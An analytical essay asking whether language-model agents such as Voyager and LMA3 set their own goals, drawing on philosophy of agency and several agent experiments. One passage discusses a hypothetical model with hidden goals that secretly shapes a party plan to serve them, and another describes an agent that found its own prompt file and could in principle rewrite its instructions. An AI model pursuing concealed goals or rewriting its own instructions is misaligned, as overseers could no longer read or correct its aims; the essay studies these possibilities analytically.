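In one example, the goal is to rearrange a yellow apple and a yellow potato in the kitchen cupboard. The goal generator divides this into picking up each item and putting each one in the cupboard. The agent has stored the shortest sequence of actions it knows for each of these smaller goals, and it runs the sequences one after another. It uses any remaining steps to act at random, favouring actions it has rarely taken. If it opens the dishwasher, the relabeler can describe this as an achievement, and the agent can pursue "open the dishwasher" as a goal later.

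The agent acts at random in the first episode, then for 4,000 episodes picks goals at random from those the relabeler has already found. The goal generator starts only after that.

LMA3 collected about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions in 10,000 episodes, but this overstates the variety of behaviour because "grab the apple" and "pick up the apple" count separately. Colas and colleagues also wrote 69 goals that people might care about, such as slicing a potato, and didn't show them to the agent. After training, the agent had stored successful sequences for 98% of these goals. However, on 100 attempts that people also judged, the reward function wrongly accepted 9% of the failures and wrongly rejected 9% of the successes.

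The goal generator made little difference. A version that never used it and kept picking past achievements at random also reached 98%. The generator increased the diversity of goals only slightly, and its complex goals nearly all involved preparing a meal, which Colas and colleagues attribute to how limited the kitchen environment is.

Changing the list of 11 sample goals in the relabeler's prompt had a much larger effect. When Colas and colleagues replaced simple samples, such as roasting a white onion, with more elaborate ones, such as using the oven for the second time, the diversity of the agent's goals rose sharply. What LMA3 tries to do depends heavily on how people describe achievements to it, although it can run without the elaborate samples and the researchers describe it as needing no human input.

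Colas and colleagues wouldn't see this as disqualifying. They use the language model as a crude stand-in for human culture, because people also learn what to want from one another. The bigger difficulty is that their own definition requires an intrinsic drive, and in LMA3 the drive to find new goals comes from the program's fixed loop. LMA3 doesn't yet choose goals based on its own progress or uncertainty, though Colas and colleagues propose this as future work.

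### Four cases

The accounts are easier to compare on a case that none of them was designed for, such as this one from *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988). Suppose you want to see the 25th century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. You can't rely on your descendants to look after it. A fixed installation might end up in the path of a new road, so you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can move.

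Since you will be unconscious, the robot has to make its own plans. It must find energy, anticipate danger and perhaps form alliances with other robots competing for the same supplies. It will derive secondary goals from its ultimate goal of keeping you alive, and some of these may lead to projects that last a century. Another robot might persuade it to put some other mission ahead of your survival.

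The table applies each account to this robot and to three other cases. The random task generator draws tasks from a list and has a machine carry them out. The employee's boss asks for "something worth researching". Only the thermostat verdict in the Franklin and Graesser column comes directly from the original texts. The others follow from the definitions, some more certainly than others.

| Does it have goals of its own? | Luck and d'Inverno | Castelfranchi | Franklin and Graesser | Colas and colleagues |
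|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | Yes | No |
| Random task generator | No | No | Yes, if the machine senses the results | Not with a fixed list |
| Employee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if interest drives the work |
| Dennett's robot | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Probably not |

The accounts disagree most clearly about the thermostat. For Franklin and Graesser, it is enough that a purpose is at work in the device. Castelfranchi would point out that the owner sets the temperature, and Colas and colleagues would point out that the thermostat never learns a new goal. Luck and d'Inverno would probably call it an agent without motivations. But they define their robot's hunger as maintaining its power level, which seems little different from maintaining a temperature. The robot seems more independent because it switches between several motivations, but their definition requires only one.

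The random generator is a useful control because it can produce endless variety without preferring any task. Its choices don't depend on the situation, and it gives up nothing to pursue one task over another. Its tasks don't fit well into Luck and d'Inverno's account, because they come neither from a motivation nor from anybody who wanted those particular results. Colas and colleagues don't object to randomness, since LMA3 itself picks goals at random for thousands of episodes. They compared it with an agent that also picked at random, but from a list of 69 goals they had written. They consider LMA3 autotelic because it builds its own list.

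The employee chooses her own tasks within an open brief, but the aim of finding a project came from her boss. Under all four accounts, she can still have goals of her own, because she has a life outside the brief. In Castelfranchi's terms, she has adopted her boss's goal for reasons such as a salary or an interest in the subject, and she could refuse. If the boss cancels the project and she keeps working on it at weekends, the project has become hers in a stronger sense. If she worked only for the salary, she would stop, and her research would not be autotelic even though she chose the topic.

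An artificial agent can be given the same instructions as an employee and choose its own tasks without having anything comparable to the employee's salary, curiosity or option to resign. The comparison therefore supports the claim that the agent has discretion over its tasks, but not that it has its own reasons for choosing them.

The accounts disagree most interestingly about Dennett's robot. Its situation closely resembles the tyre-fitting robot's, so Luck and d'Inverno should call it autonomous. Colas and colleagues would probably not call it autotelic, because it learns in order to protect the capsule and not to master anything for its own sake. In Castelfranchi's relational view, the robot is autonomous from its rivals, which want it to do other things, but it is still carrying out its owner's purpose, though with great executive freedom. But he also lists evolved and engineered motives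 together as goals that an agent is simply given. If evolved motives can be a person's own, he needs a further reason to deny that the robot's motives can be its own.

The robot example also shows that an agent can set its own goals in some of the four senses but not others. The robot chooses its steps from the beginning, and its mission is loose enough to resemble an open brief, but it doesn't originate its final aim. If another robot persuades it to adopt a different mission, it revises an aim against its instructions, although the new aim also comes from somebody else.

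### Whether an outside origin matters

Dennett designed the case for a dispute about intentionality, the way thoughts and sentences are about something. Some philosophers hold that human thoughts are about things in their own right, while a machine's states are about things only because people use them that way. Dennett names Jerry Fodor, John Searle and Fred Dretske among them. The same dispute arises over goals, since a computer encyclopedia seems to have the goal of answering questions only because people built it for that.

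One argument that an agent's goals are not its own uses the example of a vending machine designed to accept American quarters. Suppose someone moves it to Panama, where some quarter-balboa coins have the same size, weight and metal. The machine itself has not changed, but accepting a quarter-balboa, which was a mistake in the United States, is now correct, and accepting an American quarter is now a mistake. The machine's purpose must therefore depend on the people around it. If an agent's aim likewise depends on what somebody else wants from it, it seems wrong to call the aim the agent's own, however cleverly the agent pursues it.

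Dennett accepts this description of the vending machine but denies that people are fundamentally different. He argues that if the robot's purposes are merely borrowed because someone built it to preserve a sleeping owner, then human purposes are borrowed too. He adopts Richard Dawkins's view that organisms are survival machines that natural selection shaped to preserve their genes. On this view, human desires ultimately exist because they helped genes survive.

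Dennett concludes that no one's intentionality is original. A reader who finds that too strong can use the same argument to conclude that a goal can come from outside an agent and still belong to it. Dennett notes that people can ignore their genes' interests and decide for themselves what is most worth pursuing. Someone who uses contraception, for example, acts on desires that evolution supplied, but for ends it did not favour.

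Defenders of the distinction can reply that natural selection has no desires or foresight and gives no orders, so a person who acts on an evolved desire isn't working for evolution. The robot's owner, by contrast, built it to carry out a definite plan. Dennett acknowledges this difference, which fits well with Castelfranchi's view that an agent is autonomous from someone. On this reply, the robot's aim is a problem because it came from another agent who wanted the robot to serve it, not because it came from outside.

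Upbringing poses a problem for this reply. Colas and colleagues point out that most of the goals people care about, such as finishing college or learning the piano, are influenced by other people. Parents may deliberately instil such a goal for their own reasons, and it may still become as much the child's own as any other. If so, another person's intention doesn't disqualify a goal either. The difference may be that the grown child can reconsider the piano, weigh it against other things and give it up. Whether a goal is the agent's own would then depend on what the agent can do with it now rather than on how it began.

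Dretske's compromise, in correspondence that Dennett quotes, is that an artifact could acquire original intentionality through learning but could not have it when it is first made. Applied to goals, this would mean that designers supply an agent's first aims, and that later ones could become its own through experience. Fodor objects that there is no clear point at which the learning period ends and the results start to count. Dennett adds that a newly hatched cuckoo rolls other eggs out of the nest without having learned to. A theory that recognises only learned purposes has trouble explaining this behaviour, which has an obvious purpose.

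The two views of what makes a goal an agent's own also need different evidence. If ownership depends on the goal's history, the evidence has to come from records of how people designed, trained and instructed the agent. Testing the agent alone would not be enough, just as no test could tell a US vending machine from a physically identical one built to order for Panama. If ownership depends on what the agent can do with the goal now, an experimenter can learn something by changing the instructions and seeing whether the goal changes too.

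## Whether proposing tasks carries out the designers' instruction

Wang and colleagues published Voyager's full prompts, so anyone can check where its aims come from. A sceptic can use the prompts to argue that Voyager doesn't set its own goals:

1. The designers wrote Voyager's ultimate goal and the criteria for a good task.
2. GPT-4 chooses each task because it fits that goal and those criteria.
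3. A task chosen to serve an aim that someone else supplied is a means to that aim, not a self-set goal.

So Voyager carries out its designers' instruction when it proposes tasks. The sceptic can accept that Voyager chooses its own tasks, as anyone with an open-ended assignment does. The sceptic denies only that Voyager has goals of its own in a stronger sense.

Wang and colleagues use language that fits both views. They want an agent that looks for new tasks "in a self-driven manner", and they describe Voyager's curriculum as "driven by curiosity". But they say that GPT-4 bases the curriculum on an "overarching goal", and they call the opening lines of the prompt "directives". The two descriptions are compatible if "self-driven" means that nobody intervenes during a run.

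### Signs of an instruction in the design

Voyager's ultimate goal is in the system message, the part of a request to GPT-4 that comes before the details of the agent's current situation. Wang and colleagues describe a system message as a high-level instruction that guides the model throughout a conversation.

The agents Voyager was compared with provide better evidence. Wang and colleagues told ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT to "explore the world and get as many items as possible", which is plainly an order. Voyager's brief is longer and puts more emphasis on variety, but the task is much the same, and Wang and colleagues compared all four agents by the number of distinct items found. The researchers think ReAct and Reflexion did badly because such an abstract goal is "challenging to execute without an appropriate curriculum". If they are right, the curriculum is a method for carrying out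 an order.

AutoGPT is the closest comparison. GPT-4 splits the order it is given into subgoals and writes a new list if three subgoals in a row fail to produce a new item. AutoGPT found 11, 22 and 25 kinds of item in its three runs. Few people would say that AutoGPT set itself these subgoals in any deep sense. In Voyager, GPT-4 writes the tasks one at a time, using an up-to-date report and a list of criteria. This probably accounts for some of Voyager's better results, but better planning doesn't turn the designers' assignment into GPT-4's own goal.

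People can also take over the curriculum's job. When Wang and colleagues had Voyager build a house and a portal, one method had a person divide the work into steps and assign them in order. They describe this person as "equivalent to" the automatic curriculum. In other experiments, they replaced GPT-4's proposals with random tasks or a fixed list. The rest of Voyager attempts whatever task it receives, so it has no preferences about what to do. But the fact that GPT-4 can be replaced is weak evidence about its proposals, because a school can replace its head teacher and her decisions are still her own while she has the job.

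Some of Voyager's apparent preferences are also written into the prompt. The rule against building shelters includes a first-person reason: "I don't want to stay in one place." A human player who said this would be reporting a preference, but Voyager's designers wrote the sentence before the bot ever played.

Voyager made a full set of iron armour in all three of its main runs, possibly because of the criterion about upgrading equipment. AutoGPT, whose instruction didn't mention equipment, never made armour, although it had iron ingots in two runs. However, AutoGPT made less progress in general, so the difference may have other causes.

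### A brief that leaves most of the content open

The first objection is that the designers decided very little. Their instruction was to discover as many diverse things as possible, and it didn't mention clocks or spyglasses. Voyager's three main runs used the same prompt and produced 105 kinds of item between them, but only 30 appeared in all three runs, and 52 appeared in just one. The landscape explains part of the variation. For example, cactus and bamboo came from the run that crossed a desert and a bamboo jungle, and the snowball came from the run that crossed snowy plains. But GPT-4 also had to judge what was possible, what was interesting and what would count as different from earlier finds, which it learned to do in training rather than from the instruction.

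One could therefore say that the designers supplied a theme and GPT-4 supplied almost everything else.

Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, are more sceptical that a loose brief lets an agent set its own goals. They write that "there is no absolute open-endedness" and that an agent's immediate goals are "always constrained by its implementation or system prompt", citing Voyager. They say this is true even of a prompt as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment". They want to build agents whose behaviour seems unlimited from the outside, so that "it appears they are choosing their own goals". A vague prompt makes an agent look more independent because its choices are harder to predict, but the designers still wrote the prompt.

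Instructions often leave most of the decisions to the person carrying them out. An architect whose client says "surprise me" deserves credit for the design but is still carrying out the client's commission. Likewise, GPT-4 may deserve credit for proposing the clock and still be carrying out its designers' instruction.

The content GPT-4 adds may not be its own either. Colas and colleagues suppose that the model in LMA3 mainly reflects the interests of the people whose writing it learned from. If the same is true of GPT-4, the content comes from players and authors in general rather than from Voyager's designers, but it still comes from outside the agent.

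This objection doesn't refute the first premise, which is only that the designers wrote the goal and the criteria. They wrote both, however much they left open.

### Tasks proposed out of habit

The second premise is harder to establish because it is about the cause of each proposal. Almost anything a new player does in Minecraft leads to some discovery, so a task can easily fit Voyager's goal without GPT-4 having chosen it for that reason. For example, the sample response in the prompt proposes getting a wood log because the inventory is empty, and doesn't mention the ultimate goal. GPT-4 might have proposed wood under almost any instructions, because players usually begin by collecting it.

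Nachkov and colleagues saw something similar in an agent that works in a folder of computer files. The agent uses a language model with four billion parameters, small by current standards. If the user doesn't supply a task, the agent has to propose one. The researchers also encouraged it to be curious, to read and summarise the files in the folder, and to record its progress.

Over several unsupervised runs, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a temperature converter, checkers for leap years, prime numbers and palindromes, and several programs that test for perfect or square numbers. None of these would help it explore the folder. Because they are typical beginner programming exercises, Nachkov and colleagues conclude that the agent was following patterns in its training data, and they suspect that nobody had trained the model to come up with tasks.

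This evidence is only suggestive. The researchers describe what they saw without giving counts and did not examine the training data. GPT-4 is also much more capable, and Voyager's prompt has more detailed criteria. But the example shows that an agent can respond to a request for tasks with whatever is most familiar.

GPT-4's proposals to craft a copper sword may also have come from a familiar pattern, or GPT-4 may have been trying to follow the instruction to find better equipment and been wrong about what was available. Impossible proposals are therefore not good evidence either way, since a mistaken attempt to follow an instruction is still an attempt to follow it.

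A more dramatic possibility is that the model has a hidden goal. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a future model that develops its own goals and, when asked to organise a Valentine's Day party, writes a plan that secretly serves those goals. They consider this unlikely when the model is part of a language-model agent. Nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, so it has no reason to mislead. Its weights also stay the same while the agent runs, so it would have to store any long-term plan in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

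Most of this applies to Voyager, although the request for code tells GPT-4 that later programs will reuse its functions. But the argument about memory rules out only plans. A habit needs no memory between requests, because the same weights produce the same tendency each time. GPT-4 could therefore steadily influence Voyager's direction without any hidden goal.

A defender of the second premise can reply that even a habitual proposal answers a request, just as a waiter who recommends the same dish to everyone is still doing what his customers ask. This reply weakens the premise, which no longer implies that GPT-4 weighs each task against the ultimate goal. But the weaker premise may be enough for the conclusion, because the software prompts GPT-4 for a suitable task and GPT-4 supplies one.

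Even if proposing tasks doesn't carry out the designers' instruction, that wouldn't show that Voyager sets its own goals. If GPT-4 proposes collecting wood because players usually start with wood, the proposal reflects a habit rather than a goal. Changing the instruction would help show how much habit contributes to the proposals.

### Aims that come from someone else

The third premise is the easiest to dispute, because many human goals also come from other people, as when parents want a child to learn the piano.

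Colas and colleagues rely on this point when they argue that agents learning in isolation can't be expected to arrive at goals people care about. They say agents should first learn other people's goals, then "modify and combine them to build their own". An earlier agent, Imagine, is their simplest example. If it knows the goals "cut the apple", "pick the apple" and "cut the parsley", it can combine them to form "pick up the parsley", which nobody gave it. Their later agent, LMA3, had more unusual goals, such as wasting food or using all three types of potato in one dish.

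"Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models" calls LMA3 autotelic because the agent "generates its own goals, computes its own rewards". Voyager does something close to both, since GPT-4 writes the tasks and judges whether the agent has completed them. A researcher who works on autotelic agents could reasonably describe Voyager's tasks as self-generated, even if the aim behind them comes from the designers.

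Voyager has much less freedom over its ultimate goal than over its tasks. The software sends the same lines stating the goal with each request for a task, and no component can edit them, so the goal stays fixed whatever happens during a run.

Nachkov and colleagues gave their agent more freedom by letting it refine, change or replace any task the user supplies. It can also read and write files, and it found the file that contains its own prompt template. In principle, such an agent could rewrite its own instructions. But the permission to replace a task is part of those instructions, and the agent seemed not to recognise itself in what it read. It could answer questions about "the agent" in the source code, but failed when the researchers phrased them as questions about itself.

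A received aim can also lead to a new one when a means becomes an end. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an agent that researchers trained by reinforcement learning to open chests with keys. Training had many chests and few keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers moved the agent to a place with many keys and few chests, it collected keys as well as opening chests. The agent had apparently come to treat keys as an end.

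Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect language-model agents to avoid this mistake. An agent told that its goal is to open chests and that keys are useful for this should stop collecting keys once it has enough. If they are right, Voyager will also treat its tasks as means to an end. It would smelt iron only as long as it could use the iron to discover or make something.

Voyager can't come to value smelting the way the key-collecting agent came to value keys, because training changed that agent's weights, while the weights of GPT-4, which proposes Voyager's tasks, stay fixed. A system like SIMA 2, which trains on attempts at tasks that a model proposes, could in principle develop a lasting tendency to pursue something that was first proposed as a means.

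The sceptic can repair the third premise by narrowing it. In the narrower version, a task isn't a self-set goal if it serves an aim that someone else supplied and the agent cannot revise. This still excludes Voyager's tasks but allows most human goals to count as self-set.

The new version also has a difficulty. A mother may be unable to stop caring about her child, but nobody would conclude that her aim of protecting the child is someone else's. One possible answer is that her care is connected to her memories, her feelings and many of her other plans, whereas Voyager's written aim is a few lines of text that anyone with access to the prompt can delete. Deleting them might not remove the behaviour, though, if GPT-4 tends to propose similar tasks anyway.

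### Who holds the goal

If Voyager has a goal, it is hard to tell which part of the system has it. The prompt that requests a task includes the words "My ultimate goal", but GPT-4's role in it is mentor, and "me" is the player it advises. Only two of the six prompts that Wang and colleagues published contain the ultimate goal.

| Request | Model | Role in the prompt | Contains the ultimate goal? |
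|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a task | GPT-4 | Tells "me" the next task | Yes |
| Ask questions about the game | GPT-3.5 | Helps "me" decide the next task | Yes |
| Answer those questions | GPT-3.5 | Answers "my question" | No |
| Write a program | GPT-4 | Writes code for any task "specified by me" | No |
| Check the result | GPT-4 | Assesses "my progress" | No |
| Describe a program | GPT-3.5 | Summarises code | No |

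According to the first prompt, GPT-4 decides what the player should do next. In the second, the player decides with some help. In the fourth, the player gives GPT-4 a task, although the task originally came from GPT-4. Software fills in the bot's situation and passes text from one request to the next, so the word "me" in the prompts doesn't refer to a person.

GPT-4 might hold the goal, but it could also propose tasks that serve the goal without sharing it, just as a chess coach may have no wish to become world champion. GPT-4 also isn't given the ultimate goal when it writes and checks programs. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, doubt that language models by themselves have desires stable enough for them to count as agents.

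They think the case is much stronger for a complete language-model agent, including its stored text and the program that connects its parts. They compare the language model to the cerebral cortex because it does most of the agent's thinking but isn't the whole agent. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville, where each resident is an agent with a written description. One resident's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. She invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in her plans.

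On their account, the best candidate for a desire in such an agent is a stored sentence of the form "You desire that P". The sentence counts because the program makes it guide what the agent does. It doesn't matter that a researcher wrote it. They also draw on the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definition of desire, which can be paraphrased as

x desires P if x is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring about P, were x's beliefs true

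Voyager as a whole fits this definition fairly well. It tends to do things that lead to discoveries, and when one program fails, it tries another. GPT-4 alone has no such tendency, because its answers depend on which request the software sends.

Applying the account to Voyager takes some care because Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini developed it for agents like the residents of Smallville. *AI Wellbeing* lists Voyager only as a potential example of a language agent, while their other paper lists it without this qualification. Voyager's aim also appears in the prompt as the goal of a player whom GPT-4 is supposed to help, rather than being stored as "You desire".

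Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that Voyager is "given the final goal" and is "specifically designed to perfect its capacities". The second phrase refers to perfectionism, the theory that a being's life goes well to the extent that it develops the capacities that make it the kind of being it is. They suggest that, on this theory, Voyager or a similar system could come to have significant wellbeing. This is consistent with their saying that the goal came from the designers, because a system can have a goal it did not set.

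However, their own test for genuine mental states makes it hard to treat the whole system as what has those states. A marionette can move in very complicated ways, but it has no beliefs or desires, because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain it. They apply the same reasoning to companies. If Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer files the papers because of her beliefs about what Microsoft is doing, so Microsoft doesn't really have beliefs of its own.

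Voyager's designers are not puppeteers in this sense, because they had no thoughts about the particular clock that the bot made in its third run. GPT-4 is a more serious candidate, because before each task it writes out its reasoning about what the player should do. If this reasoning counts as thought, GPT-4 is to Voyager roughly what the lawyer is to Microsoft, and Voyager fails the test even though GPT-4 is one of its parts. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that GPT-4 is the agent's cortex and not a separate thinker. That seems reasonable, but it depends on GPT-4 having no relevant thoughts of its own, which is disputed.

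Alternatively, Voyager may have no goal of its own. The designers wanted an agent that explores, and the sentence in the prompt may control its behavior as a setting controls a thermostat. Calling exploration Voyager's goal would then be a convenient way to predict what the system will do.

None of these answers refutes the sceptic's argument. If GPT-4 is only a mentor, its proposals serve a goal that the prompt attributes to someone else. If the whole system holds the goal, it was still given that goal. The question matters more for the claim that the agent sets "its own" goals, since anyone who claims this has to explain which part of Voyager "its" refers to.

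### An instruction that never finishes

Most instructions have a point at which the work is done. Let N(t) be the number of different things an agent has discovered by time t. An instruction to discover 50 things is complete as soon as

N(t) ≥ 50

"As many as possible" sets no such threshold, since an agent that has made 50 discoveries may be able to make another. An agent could eventually collect every item on Minecraft's finite list, but the goal in Voyager's prompt also includes completing as many diverse tasks as possible, and there is no complete list of those. An agent could in principle become the best player in the world, but no part of Voyager checks whether it has.

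Voyager's program has the same structure. In the published pseudocode, every step from proposing a task to recording the result is inside a `while True` loop, which repeats until something outside it stops the program. GPT-4 judges whether each task is complete but has no way to report that the exploration as a whole is complete. In the main experiments, runs ended at the researchers' limit of 160 iterations.

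Proposing tasks can look like an independent drive. The agent always finds something else to do without being asked again. It adapts to a desert or a snowfield, gives up on one task and turns to another, and carries on after the bot has died. It also does things that are useful only later. One sample task in the critic's prompt is to put useless items in a chest. This doesn't discover anything, but it frees space in the inventory. The instruction to "discover diverse things" also resembles a motivation as Luck and d'Inverno define it, since it leads to goals without describing a particular state of the world.

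The bot's persistence comes from the loop and would be the same under a very different instruction. If the designers had told GPT-4 to propose mining three blocks of dirt every time, the bot would keep collecting dirt for as long as the program ran, but it wouldn't seem curious.

ReAct persisted without appearing curious. Like Voyager, it was told to explore and collect items indefinitely, and it kept generating programs until it reached the limit. It found only four kinds of item in two of its runs and two kinds in the third. Voyager seems more driven because it keeps succeeding at new things, which is evidence of a better method but not of a more independent aim.

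A drive such as hunger also varies in strength, unlike Voyager's instruction. Hunger grows when an animal hasn't eaten, competes with fear and tiredness, and fades after a meal. Voyager's software sends GPT-4 the instruction in the same words after a long series of failures as after the discovery of a diamond, and GPT-4 has to propose another task either way.

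## What agents do when the instruction is replaced, weakened or removed

If Voyager's task proposals follow from its designers' instruction, a different instruction should lead to different proposals. The cleanest test would change only the lines that state the ultimate goal and keep the model, world and software the same. Smyth and Suglia's building version of Voyager came close, but they also changed the model and added screenshots. Other researchers have given agents a fixed aim, a vague one or none at all. Their studies differ in model and setting, so the table lists what changed between runs within each study.

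| Agents | What the prompt asked for | What differed between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Four players in Minecraft | Defeat the Ender Dragon | Nothing (one run) |
| One agent in a folder of files | Propose a task and solve it | The wording of the prompt |
| One agent with a memory and an operator to write to | Nothing in particular | The model |
| GenericAgent, on a user's computer at night | Carry on while the user is away | Nothing (one session) |
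| One agent in a text-based game | Explore freely | The model and its training |

### One fixed aim: the Ender Dragon

In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents a single goal that can be completed. Each agent ran on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, and controlled one player through Mineflayer, the library Voyager uses. The agents started in a random world on Easy difficulty. They had no curriculum, no skill library and no ready-made helper functions beyond Mineflayer and its route-finding plugin.

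The instructions about the game were one paragraph long, plus a brief note about the team. They named the dragon's defeat as "the only criterion", allowed any means within the rules of survival mode, and prescribed no strategy, leaving the players to decide how to share the work. The agents also received general instructions that Google DeepMind uses for every environment, which told them to check the result of each action, build reusable tools, record lessons in a shared memory, report honestly, and pursue the objective without exploiting flaws in the environment.

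The team killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. By then the agents had written 2,783 programs, 22% of which ended in an error, and their players had died 605 times. The four agents' use of the model would have cost about $520 at Google's introductory prices.

Ten minutes into the run, the player janesick proposed a division of labour in the game's chat. Another player, auratian, answered with a different plan within a minute, and the players soon settled into roles. One looked for food, beds and flint, one mined diamonds, one smelted iron and made tools, and one prepared a portal to the Nether. The portal was working after 1 hour and 42 minutes.

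The next stage was to make twelve Eyes of Ender, which open the way to the dragon. These require ender pearls, which tall creatures called Endermen drop, and blaze powder from fortresses in the Nether. Three players built shelters with ceilings too low for an Enderman and collected pearls from inside, while janesick found a fortress. An Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold when a player throws it. The agent controlling janesick threw two from different places and calculated where their paths crossed. That point was 43 metres from the room it needed.

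The fight took nearly 14 hours, and the dragon killed players 69 times. Ten crystals on tall pillars kept restoring its health. About 21 hours into the run, auratian identified the problem and suggested climbing to the crystals on stacks of dirt. The team destroyed all ten over the next 4 hours and 40 minutes, and the dragon died 39 minutes later.

Much of this behaviour differs from Voyager's in ways consistent with the changed instruction. Voyager's prompt discourages repetition, but the Gemini agents spent half the run on one fight. Voyager's prompt also rules out shelters and building, whereas the Gemini agents built shelters, a bridge and a staircase because these helped them reach the dragon.

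They also gave up their players' lives when that was useful. When the dragon got stuck, the agents could reset it only by emptying the region of players, so all four jumped into the void within six minutes. Death has few consequences in Minecraft, since players respawn at their beds, but the episode suggests that the agents treated survival as a means to the objective.

Helping a teammate could serve the objective too. When auratian drowned while carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender, two players told bulicame where the items were and when they would disappear. Bulicame recovered them with two and a half minutes left. The instructions didn't mention rescues, but the team needed the Eyes to reach the dragon.

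All of this is evidence that the agents chose their own steps toward a goal they were given, which is the weakest sense of setting one's own goals. It is weaker evidence that they did nothing else, because Faldor and colleagues describe how the team won and don't classify the programs by purpose. Their account might omit a player who spent ten programs collecting flowers.

The run also differs from Voyager's in model, software and number of players. Gemini 4 Argon might behave differently from GPT-4 even with Voyager's prompt. A second run that told the same four agents to discover as many diverse things as possible would separate the effect of the instruction from the effects of these differences.

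### Helpers and the instruction to make them

The agents kept 42 helper functions available between programs, including one that keeps a bot afloat in water and one that counts items. Nineteen minutes into the run, gyldenia warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting command and explained how to avoid it. A helper with this workaround appears in 655 programs, almost a quarter of the total, and all four agents used it. Another helper, which stops code left running by an earlier program, appears in 1,519 programs, or 55%.

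These figures measure reuse more directly than anything in the Voyager paper. They don't show how much time the helpers saved, because Faldor and colleagues did not run the team without them. The agents also didn't start making tools entirely on their own initiative. The researchers asked for reusable tools and shared notes in the general instructions but left open which tools to make, much as Voyager's designers left open which items to discover.

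### The day after the win

The session continued for about a day after the dragon died, but the players ran only 56 of their 2,839 programs in that time. They had run about 102 programs an hour before the win. If the day lasted 24 hours, the rate then fell to a little over two an hour.

Unlike Voyager's instruction, this one could be completed. Once the agents had completed it, activity in the game nearly stopped, as one would expect if the objective had been driving them. This was also an unusual chance to see whether they had other aims, because they had an established world, good equipment and no assigned task left.

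Faldor and colleagues don't describe what the 56 programs did. The agents might have been building something or checking that the dragon was dead. Faldor and colleagues also don't say how often the software prompted the agents during that day, so the drop could come from the software rather than the agents' choices. The cost figures don't settle the question. The whole session cost about $290 more than the players' work up to the win, but this includes a fifth agent that monitored the game throughout.

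Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that one run cannot show how reliably the team would succeed. They also note that Mineflayer gave the agents information hidden from human players, including the dragon's internal state, and that the model already had extensive knowledge of Minecraft. The agents could therefore choose their plan without having to invent most of it.

### A weaker instruction: choosing tasks in a folder

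Nachkov and colleagues let their file-folder agent, which ran on the small model Qwen3-4B, decide more for itself. It wrote itself a task at the start of each run and could save notes for later runs.

The agent listed and read the files around it only when the system prompt encouraged exploration, and even then it often got stuck rereading the same files. This is the most direct evidence in any of these studies that exploration came from an instruction, because the model and the setting stayed the same.

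But the prompt explains less about the tasks, such as writing a calculator or a prime checker. Apparently, the instruction determined whether the agent looked around, and much of what the instruction left open came from habits learned in training.

The agent sometimes repeated a task from an earlier run simply because it had not recorded completing it, or had saved the result but not the task. The tasks were most varied when the researchers encouraged it to store the task, the actions and the outcome together. Its repeated programs about square numbers resulted from these missing records, so they are not evidence of a special interest in the subject. Voyager avoids this problem because its software keeps the list of completed tasks.

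Nachkov and colleagues also occasionally told the agent to prefer certain tasks because they were more novel. The agent adjusted its next task sensibly, but it didn't store the advice, so the effect soon disappeared. An agent with a frozen model keeps an aim only if it saves the aim somewhere or the software repeats it in every request for a task, as Voyager's does.

These observations come from a small model and are again reported without counts. A stronger model might not get stuck in loops or lose track of its tasks.

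### No assigned task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents no task. He tested six models released by mid-2025, running each three times for ten cycles. In each cycle, the agent could reason, read and write to a persistent memory, and send messages to a human operator. The software then started the next cycle by giving the agent its last response as a note to itself. The agent could not run code or act outside this system.

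Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent set up a project and worked on it over several cycles. In four, it designed experiments on its own behaviour. In the other seven, it developed philosophical ideas about its own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
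| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three models followed the same pattern in all their runs. If the 18 patterns had been assigned to the models at random, at least three models would have been this consistent only about 1% of the time. Every model received the same prompt, so the differences between them are good evidence that models have their own tendencies when the instruction leaves open what to do. Szeider thinks these tendencies probably reflect the models' training and design rather than self-awareness.

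In one run, o3 had no task but stuck with a single project for eight cycles. This looks a lot like pursuing a goal, though nobody had suggested one. The agent began by studying ant colonies, whose scent trails have inspired methods for finding good routes through a network. In the third cycle, it started developing the idea of a "negative" scent that would mark routes to avoid. It then worked out a simplified mathematical model, wrote code it couldn't run, and spent the last cycle looking for bugs.

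However, Szeider had removed only the task. The system prompt told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted, but it also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. The o3 agent's first stated objective, to "Build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration", repeated the prompt's phrase "continuous exploration". The agent chose ants itself, but the prompt had told it to explore.

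The prompt may also have encouraged agents to write about themselves. It told them they existed in cycles and had persistent memories, and the setting contained little else to investigate. A model that turned to philosophy in this setting might turn to mining or farming in Minecraft. Ten cycles in one setting are not enough to show which of these tendencies would carry over to another.

The operator had some influence too. When a Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to see what it would investigate when left free, and later gave it examples of emergence, its chosen topic. In one run with Claude Opus, the operator questioned a connection the agent had made to a theorem in logic, and the agent then turned to more scientific ideas. The operator had many more chances to influence some models than others. Sonnet sent the operator an average of 8.3 messages per run,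 compared with 0.7 for o3.

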